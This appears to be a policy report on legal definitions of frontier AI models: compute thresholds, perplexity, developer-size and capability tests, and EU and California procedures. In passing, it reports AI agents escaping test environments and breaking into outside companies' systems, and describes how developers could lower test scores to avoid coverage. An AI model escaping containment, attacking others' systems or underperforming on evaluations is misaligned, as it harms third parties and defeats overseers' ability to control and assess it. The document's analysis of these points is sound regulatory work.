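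Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a related argument on the day of McCandlish's statement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss and discussed how developers might use such measures to slow down. According to a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Computation would remain perhaps the most important resource for that research, because experiments use so much of it, but a law based only on the total training compute of one model would miss most of this computation.

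If Kaplan is right, the American threshold could eventually miss a leading developer altogether. McCandlish's statement doesn't show that this has happened, because it gives no totals for individual models. "Most" could include many small, cheap models that nobody expected to exceed 10^26. A model that advanced the frontier in February could also be well behind it by December.

Outsiders can only guess which models are on which side of the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the discussion that backslashN started, points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that several earlier Opus models used less. Before the disclosure, Ryan Greenblatt had speculated that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If these guesses are correct, California's definition still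 covers Anthropic's most capable models but misses the next tier down, including some models that were the best available a few months earlier.

The totals also depend on the counting rules. The same Claude model could be below 10^26 FLOP if Anthropic leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, as California's wording may allow, and above it under the EU's guidelines, which count that compute.

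Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, but there are reasons to take it seriously. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively, since the leading developers usually keep such figures secret, and he used it to argue for a rule that would cover more of his own company's models. Still, a reputation for efficient training is valuable to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

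The disclosure also casts some doubt on the counts of models above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had estimated that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure he halved his estimate of how many chips Anthropic had used. Epoch AI also estimates training compute when developers don't publish it. If its estimates are also too high, fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP than its database suggests, and forecasts based on the database are too high as well. Over-inclusion would then be less serious than it appears, and under-inclusion more serious.

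backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient. Someone who wanted to match it would still need 10^26, and would need more than that to match Fable 5.2. On those assumptions the threshold would still catch an attempt to reproduce the best models, though it would not do so for long if methods kept improving.

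### Anthropic's proposal

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed that the law cover large developers' models at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes its training is more efficient, though he acknowledges the company can't see its competitors' data.

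The proposal would lower the American threshold to match the European one. In April 2025, this would have raised the number of models above the threshold from two to about 30. By the end of 2028, it would raise the number from 81 to 165, according to the median forecasts. Many of the additional models would come from companies with revenue below $500 million, which the proposal would exempt, so it would mainly affect large companies that train a wide range of models.

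This avoids much of the usual cost of a lower threshold, since companies of that size can afford a few more release reports. But it would also cover some of their modest, inexpensive models, for which the reports would be of little use. A start-up with rich investors and little revenue would have no additional duties, however good its models were. The lower threshold might also miss some of the Claude models that took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, since they may have taken less than 10^25.

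### Why didn't SB 53 reach the Hugging Face incident?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said that the law did not cover the incident because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

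The two explanations concern separate conditions, and a developer has to report only if both are met.

| | Incident meets the legal definition | Incident does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 operations | Developer must report | No duty to report |
| Model at or below 10^26 operations | No duty to report | No duty to report |

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In National Law Review's summary, unauthorised access to a model's parameters or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes such a risk as one of an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes losses above $1 billion. A model that breaks into a company, injures nobody and causes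 $200 million of damage would meet neither condition.

The definition covers a frontier model that deceives its own developer to subvert safety controls, even if no one is hurt. A lawyer could argue that a model escaping from a test does this, but breaking through a technical barrier is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer, and the state evidently did not think the provision applied.

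The narrow definition of an incident is enough to explain why OpenAI had no duty to report. The compute threshold may also have exempted it, but that depends on the training compute of the models involved. McCandlish is poorly placed to judge, because he says Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. His explanation might fit his own company better. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic's agents also left their test environments and attacked outside systems. If any of the models involved took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic would have had no duty to report even under a much wider definition of an incident.

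California has focused on the definition. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) carries the governor's summary of the resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The summary does not mention the 10^26 threshold. This omission is consistent with the state's explanation of why the law missed the incident, though a summary is weak evidence of what the experts concluded about scope.

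Widening the definition without lowering the threshold would fix only the top row of the table. California would learn of a break-in by a model trained with more than 10^26 operations but could still miss an identical one by a model trained with 8 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold alone would not help with incidents outside the definition.

Pho says that state senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047, which had stricter duties. However, the final version of SB 1047 would not have helped with smaller models, because it had the same compute threshold as SB 53.

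In response to the incident, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the pact as a replacement for legislation. Such a pact could apply to a company's models regardless of their training compute.

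### What does a company with one frontier model owe for its others?

In California, most of a large frontier developer's duties cover only its frontier models, because the duties are worded that way. For example, the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* refers to catastrophic risk from the internal use of a developer's "frontier models".

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. In 2027, better methods allow it to train a more capable model from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

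| Duty under SB 53 | 2026 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Report at release | Required | Not required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Not required |

The company has fewer duties for its better model than for its worse one, even though it is a large frontier developer in both cases. The act's protections for employees come closest to covering the whole company, since they depend on working for a frontier developer. But the act mainly lets employees report catastrophic risk, which it also defines in terms of frontier models.

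California adds later training to the original run, so a 2027 model built on the parameters of the 2026 one would start above the threshold, even if the company trained it only a little further and sold it under a new name. Only a new model with its own, smaller training run would avoid the duties.

McCandlish's disclosure makes this a practical problem. If at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but it may have no obligations to California for most of the models it released in 2026. It can choose to apply its safety framework to all of them, but the state could not penalise it for leaving out the smaller ones.

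A test that applied only to the developer would close this gap. Any company above a certain size would have to assess all its capable models, without having to calculate each one's FLOP. But a large company would then have duties for harmless products too, unless the law used another test to decide which models deserve attention. The EU has a similar gap because its duties also apply model by model. A developer with one systemic-risk model has only the ordinary duties for its other general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates them.

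### Which error is costlier?

The developer pays for over-inclusion, while the public bears most of the risk from under-inclusion. For one additional model, covering it is worthwhile if

q × H > c

Here c is the cost of the duties, H is the harm the model might cause, and q is how much the duties reduce the probability of that harm. If the duties cost $1 million and the harm is $1 billion, roughly the minimum in SB 53's definition of catastrophe, they have to reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points to break even. If they cost $10 million, they have to reduce it by 1 percentage point. For a harm of $100 billion, the required reductions are a hundred times smaller.

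This favours wide coverage when the duties are cheap, but a cheap duty may also do little. If publishing a report barely reduces the probability of harm, it is a waste even at $50,000. Most of the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be well behind the frontier and add no danger beyond what better models have already created, so q will be close to zero for them. The case for covering the whole group depends on the few that are much more capable than their compute suggests.

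Under-inclusion is also harder to notice than over-inclusion. A company with pointless duties knows what they cost and has reason to complain. In the EU, it can also try to rebut the presumption. A company whose best models fall just below the threshold has no duty to tell anyone, and its competitors can't see its figures. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months when Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that most of its new models were below the threshold. Legislators can't count on every developer to do the same, so under-inclusion is more likely than over-inclusion to go uncorrected until something goes wrong.

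Under California's current law, covering too few models is a more serious error than covering too many. The law's duties are light, its revenue test already exempts small companies from the fullest ones, and the state has no power to add a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold. Lowering the threshold for large developers would add little to their burden, and the state would learn about models the law doesn't currently cover.

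In the EU, the risks of covering too many models and too few are more evenly balanced. The duties are heavier and the threshold is ten times lower, but the Commission can add a model that the threshold wrongly excludes and remove one that it wrongly covers. The main risk is workload. If the number of models above the threshold rises from 30 towards 165 while the AI Office's staff grows slowly, the office may be too busy with ordinary models to find the exceptional one below it.

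Covering too many models or too few would have more serious consequences in California if the state adopted the November recommendations. According to Random Lengths News, these would require independent testing, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and allow it to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Complying with such rules would cost far more than publishing a report, but might prevent far more harm. If the rules required an independent test at every stage for models above 10^25 FLOP, a large developer might pay for dozens of tests of models that pose no unusual risk. With a threshold of 10^26, the developer could avoid the tests entirely by training its most dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

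## What could define the covered models instead of a fixed number?

A law could compare each model with the best current models, test it for dangerous abilities, or measure how well it predicts text. It could also cover developers above a certain size, or let officials choose the models. Testing the model itself is the best way to find a small company with a dangerous model, but most of these tests can be run only after training, and the developer can often influence the result. Tests of developer size are easier to apply in advance, but they tend to miss small companies with dangerous models.

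### Comparing each model with the frontier

The smallest change would be to tie the compute threshold to the largest training run so far. The law would cover every general-purpose model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would keep the number of newly covered models steady at a median of 14 to 16 a year, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35.

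That stability depends on how developers divide training compute among models. In the simplified version of the method, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run is about 2.3 divided by that run's share of the year's training compute. About 23 models qualify if the largest run takes a tenth of the total, and about five qualify if it takes half. One company could therefore push most of its competitors' models out of the class by training a much larger model.

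The regulator would also have to know how large the largest run was. Developers usually keep such figures secret, and outsiders' estimates may be too high. The regulator would have to collect the totals in confidence, including from foreign companies that may refuse, and then publish a threshold. It would need to do this on a fixed date, perhaps every January for training runs that start in the next twelve months, because otherwise a developer could begin a run above the threshold and finish it below. A developer just above the threshold could not check the figure it was based on, because that figure is a competitor's trade secret.

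Some industry groups and auditors measure distance from the frontier in time instead, and count models within about a year of the best. A law could cover any model that scores at least as well, on a broad set of benchmarks, as the best model of twelve months earlier. This would catch a model that reaches the frontier with little compute. But a developer would have to test its model to know whether it qualified, and could dispute the choice of benchmarks. Scores are also imprecise, so a model near the line could fall on either side by chance.

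A class defined by time covers a wider range of capability when progress speeds up. On Epoch's index, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but it gained roughly 18 or more in the year to November 2026. Legislators could instead cover models within 14 points of the frontier. Faster progress would then move models out of the class sooner, after about six months if the frontier gained 28 points a year.

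The main weakness of relative definitions is that a model can leave the class without becoming any safer. If the largest training run grows fivefold per year, a record-setting model drops out of a class defined as being within a factor of ten of the largest run after about 17 months. It keeps its abilities, which may even have grown as users found better tools for it. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws in April 2026. Under a one-year rule it would probably leave the class during 2027, but a hospital still running unpatched software would be as vulnerable to it as before.

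Supporters of relative thresholds can reply that by then everyone else has had a year to prepare, with better models to help them. This is a fair point about software, which companies can often repair within months, but it is weaker for biological weapons because surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A law could keep a few duties in force for models that leave the class, such as protecting their parameters from theft. The number of models with some duties would then grow every year, as it does under a fixed threshold, but complying with the duties for older models would cost little.

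*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses ending a model's coverage based on how well regulators understand it. Under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. An AI law could likewise treat a model as frontier until the regulator understood its abilities and risks. That understanding is a better reason to end a developer's duties than a competitor's progress. But the regulator would need a procedure for deciding that it knew enough, and developers replace models so quickly that it might rarely complete the procedure in time.

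### Testing for dangerous abilities

Legislators who worry about hacking or biological weapons could cover the models that are good at helping with either. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that objects to fixed thresholds, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write the definition and update it regularly. The definition would be based on the capabilities that create the risks the law addresses.

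A capability definition can be general or specific. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would need a test to tell whether their next model meets such a general definition. A specific definition might cover any model that completes at least half of a set of simulated attacks on defended networks. *Legal Considerations* finds that general wording is more typical of a statute, and that specific criteria are better suited to a regulation that an agency can revise.

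In either case, the result comes too late to trigger extra care during training. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to identify. Developers can test unfinished versions, but post-training may add the decisive ability at the end. The early version of California's SB 1047 avoided this problem by relying on the performance that developers could reasonably expect. That might work for general performance, but forecasts of hacking ability have been too inaccurate to support such a rule.

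Benchmark saturation matters less for defining covered models than for measuring progress, because a model that scores 60% and one that scores 99% both pass a 50% mark. But eventually every new model passes, and the number of covered models then grows as it would under a fixed compute threshold, until the regulator writes a harder test.

Developers would also have a reason to score low. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties would discourage companies from investigating those properties or disclosing them, at a time when the public relies on the companies to do both. A company could lower its model's score without lying by using weak instructions, few attempts or a small token budget. It could also run the test several times and submit the lowest score. Suppose the pass mark is 50% and a model has a 55% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks, independently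 of the others. It will score below 50% about 13% of the time, so running the test four times would give the developer about a 44% chance of avoiding coverage.

But a lower score can also reflect a safer model. If the pass mark had been 85%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have fallen outside the class because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, a change lawmakers would probably welcome. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, however, others can train the missing knowledge back in. The rule would have to state whether testers may do the same before scoring the model.

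Independent testing would limit most of these tricks. Anthropic's framework would require developers to engage evaluators with no financial interest in them and give those evaluators access to the most capable models and unredacted risk reports. A law could also presume that a model qualifies if its developer refuses this access. Without independent testing, the test depends on companies' good faith, and thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a required risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

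### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The formula, which *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* explains term by term, is

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

N is the number of tokens in the test text. P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The exponent is the log-perplexity. It is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, and lower is better.

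In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He wants leading developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He proposed an industry standard, but a legislature could use the same measure and cover, say, every model with a log-perplexity below 0.75 on a text the regulator chooses.

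The table gives the values that OpenAI and Microsoft have published. The last two columns follow from the formula, on the usual assumption that the companies use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
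| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

As a legal measure, perplexity has two advantages over compute. It improves when a developer finds a better method, so an efficient model can't stay out of the class just because it was trained with little compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, prefers it to compute for this reason. Developers can also predict loss before a training run and track it during the run, so duties could begin before the model is finished.

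The main drawback is that perplexity barely reflects gains from post-training and reasoning. In OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities, although almost three years separate them. According to thezvi, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pachocki himself notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit just below GPT-4's value would have missed years of improvement. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, so the measure would have worked well in 2026 but badly in the two years before.

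Comparing companies is difficult because their models use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 bytes. Model A splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. Model B splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.95, for a total loss of 190. Model B predicts the text better, even though its log-perplexity, the average loss per token, is worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens fixes this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects that companies may have to report such a figure. He could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models only because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. Even OpenAI's own chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

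The choice of test text matters as much. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code. A model trained on more code will do better on this test without being more capable in general. Pachocki acknowledges that this makes the test a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. If a regulator published its test text, developers could train on it, but they couldn't check their scores if the text stayed secret. A reasonable compromise would be to use new text for each round and publish it afterwards.

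No one knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's test, either. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. As models approach the floor, each small drop in loss may reflect a larger gain in capability, so a limit that looks cautious could be much too loose.

Pachocki concedes that no one could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. He links a value of 0.76 to sudden success in mathematics, but other things were improving at the same time, and thezvi questions how much of the gain came from pretraining. Perplexity is probably better than compute for tracking one company's progress, but as a legal trigger it would still need a second test to catch models whose abilities come from post-training.

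### Covering large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier rather than try to define which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and mention spending on compute as another possible trigger.

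They compare AI with banking and medicines. Once a company has shipped a drug, the product rarely becomes riskier because of something the company does later. A financial product can become dangerous overnight when a bank's procedures fail, and American law regulates many banks according to their size. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank. Someone might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's models. Neither danger comes from a property of any one model. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold.

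In another of their examples, a covered model discovers a better design, and its developer uses the design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. If the rule applies to individual models, someone has to decide whether the new model is covered too, and what happens if people contributed half of the idea. A rule that applies to developers avoids these questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives a simpler reason to regulate developers or whole families of models. Two models that differ by a little fine-tuning will often behave alike, so testing both in full may be wasteful.

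Spending appears in a company's accounts, so a developer knows early whether it qualifies. The main disputes would be about which spending counts, because a company like Google uses the same data centres for research and for its products, and a group of firms could split a project among themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also reintroduces capability as a criterion, since it covers research aimed at a model with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that trained only weather models would fall outside the definition, but one that trained agents for office work might dispute whether it was covered.

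Fast progress affects this definition less than most others. The list of companies that spend a billion dollars on AI research changes more slowly than the list of the best models, and legislators without technical training can follow it. This is the paper's best argument, and it also addresses the problem that Anthropic could be a large frontier developer in California and still owe few duties for most of its 2026 models.

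The objection is that a small developer may have a very capable model. This was less of a concern when the paper came out in 2025, because frontier systems then cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a developer that starts from someone else's published parameters needs even less. A dozen people who fine-tuned such a model into a hacking tool would spend far less than a billion dollars. A revenue test would miss even more companies, because a start-up can spend heavily before it sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for some rules about models alongside their approach.

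### Letting officials decide

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves the definition to officials. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. It also required them to determine the score at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this power does not lie with a civilian body such as the Department of Commerce, and expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function.

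Officials can act within days of seeing a new model, and they can weigh evidence that lawmakers didn't foresee. A secret test is also hard to train for. But a developer can't predict the outcome or effectively dispute a score it isn't allowed to see, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

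The order is formally voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a framework "with mandatory implications". In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers were already affected by a definition that nobody outside the government could read.

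A proposed California ballot initiative would give a similar power to a more public body. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a commission of seven qualified members would set a capability threshold by regulation. The commission would have authority over companies that had a system above that threshold, did substantial AI research in California and were large enough by a measure such as valuation, capital raised or spending. Valuation and capital raised would identify a well-funded start-up with no sales, which a revenue test would miss.

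The commission would decide once a year which companies to regulate. If it did so every January, a company whose model crossed the threshold in February might go unregulated for eleven months. In that time, the length of the tasks that the best models can do could grow about eightfold at the latest estimated rate. Running the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it paid by regulated companies through fees. That is a lot to spend just on deciding which companies to regulate, but the commission would also review safety plans, investigate companies and issue emergency orders.

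### One model under each definition

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model scores 171 on Epoch's index, three points below the best model, and is very good at hacking. Most of its advantage comes from post-training, and its log-perplexity is an unremarkable 0.80.

Such a company would not need a billion-dollar research budget. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, renting chips for the final training run would cost about $35 million. If the company trained one such model a year, and the final run took the same share of research compute spending as at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, it would spend about $155 million to $365 million a year on research compute. Suppose staff and other costs bring the total to $500 million, and the largest training run in the world took 10^27 FLOP.

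| Definition | Does it cover the model or its developer? | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No, the model used half as much | Before training |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Before training |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | No, the line is at 10^26 | Once the regulator publishes the line |
| Within a year of the best model | Yes | After testing |
| Passes a hacking test | Yes, if the testers try hard enough | After testing |
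| Log-perplexity below 0.75 | No | During pretraining |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | At the end of the year |
| Research spending above $1 billion | No | When it sets its budget |
| Designation by the NSA director | Probably, if the NSA sees the model | When the NSA tells it |
| California commission | Depends on the scale test and the capability threshold | At the yearly decision |

The model falls outside the relative compute threshold, as it does California's present one, but only because of the compute used in the largest run, which outsiders would have to guess. If that run had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 and the model would qualify. The perplexity result depends on how the company made the model. If the company had achieved the same capability through better pretraining, the model's log-perplexity might well have been below 0.75.

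### Combining the tests

Definitions that combine several conditions differ most in whether a model has to meet all of them or just one. Suppose that each of two tests flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that covers only models flagged by both tests would cover 64% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones. If a flag from either test were enough, the law would cover 96% of the dangerous models and 36% of the harmless ones.

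The tests' errors are often not independent. The company above falls below the revenue test, the spending test and the higher compute threshold largely because it does a lot with little money. Combining two measures of size therefore adds less protection than the calculation suggests. Adding a capability test helps more because it fails for different reasons.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework mostly combines size tests. It covers a model above 10^25 FLOP only if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with no product, but the company in the example would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic acknowledges that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

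The framework handles large developers better. Their risk reports would have to discuss every model they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier model they use internally. They would have to write a separate document for a covered model mainly when it was materially more capable, in one of four risk areas, than anything they had deployed before. This test compares a company's new model with its own earlier ones, so applying it doesn't require confidential information from competitors.

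The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommends fitting the threshold to the purpose of the rule. It distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the resources used to make the model, the model's own properties (such as test results) and its impact (such as the number of users). The report considers generic developer thresholds undesirable in the current landscape, which conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's view. It prefers compute as the measure of resources, but mostly in combination with other measures, and finds test results and observed impact promising but difficult to use in practice.

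In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball also proposes a federal act with different triggers for different duties. Developers with high research spending would disclose how they assess and reduce frontier risks. Developers of models with many monthly users would publish how they intend those models to behave and what they change for children. The developer of a popular chatbot may need to meet only the second duty.

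The same principle could bring in the small company without burdening every start-up. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever its revenue, would only have to notify the regulator and let an independent evaluator test the model. If the test found dangerous capabilities, the developer would also take on the costly duties, such as strong protection against theft. A $1 million test would add about 3% to the $35 million cost of the final training run, and the government could pay for companies that can't afford it. Large developers would also have company-wide duties covering their research methods, internal security and smaller models.

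Even this design would need a way to cover models below the first line. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold per year, then after about a year and a half the company could train an equally capable model with less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would then have to lower the line or find and designate the model on its own.

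## How quickly can a legal definition be changed, and by whom?

In the EU, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the change can take effect three months after the Commission adopts it. In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. But deciding to change a number can take longer than the legal procedure. The Commission has had its power since August 2024, and France and Germany were pressing it to act by July 2025, but the EU threshold apparently hasn't changed since legislators agreed on it in 2023.

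### The Commission's power over the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, according to the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. A delegated act changes non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Its two examples of developments that could justify a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because cheaper training runs put more models above it.

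The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities, so it could supplement the FLOP count with a capability test without new legislation.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from every member state. Once it adopts the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. They have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If both confirm early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. Neither can rewrite the act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can block it by a majority of all its members, and the Council can block it by a qualified majority. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

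The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about November 2028, nine months before the period ends. Article 97 does not require it to explain before then why it has or hasn't changed the threshold.

Drafting and consultation add to the objection period, so even changing a number would probably take more than half a year. A full amendment of the AI Act recently took about eight months. The Star's *EU countries agree to adopt stricter AI rules 16 months later* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in November 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the postponement, entered into force on 27 July. Legislators were under unusual time pressure because some of the rules they wanted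 to postpone were due to apply in August. They also amended Article 97 to give the Commission new powers over high-risk systems, but did not change the 10^25 threshold.

### A review without a decision

In July 2025, the Commission was planning to brief EU governments on updating the threshold for "systemic" AI models at a meeting on 18 September. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision.

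In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That lower priority probably prolongs the Act's dependence on the threshold, because the guidelines make crossing 10^25 FLOP the main trigger for notification until the Commission adopts further criteria.

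By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. An update became more urgent in August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that depend on the threshold. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

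In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that she pointed to a scientific panel of 60 experts whose recommendations the Commission uses. The Commission can also designate a single model without changing the threshold for others. It does not appear to have officially announced that it has designated any model below 10^25 FLOP.

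### What the Commission's outside experts recommended

On 14 October 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced six studies by outside experts. They cover compute thresholds, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. The studies are advice and don't represent the Commission's position.

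In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The number of models it will cover is hard to predict, and their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

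The Commission's capacity is a large part of their argument. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. That is about one person for each model above the threshold in April 2025, before the growth that Kumar and Manning forecast.

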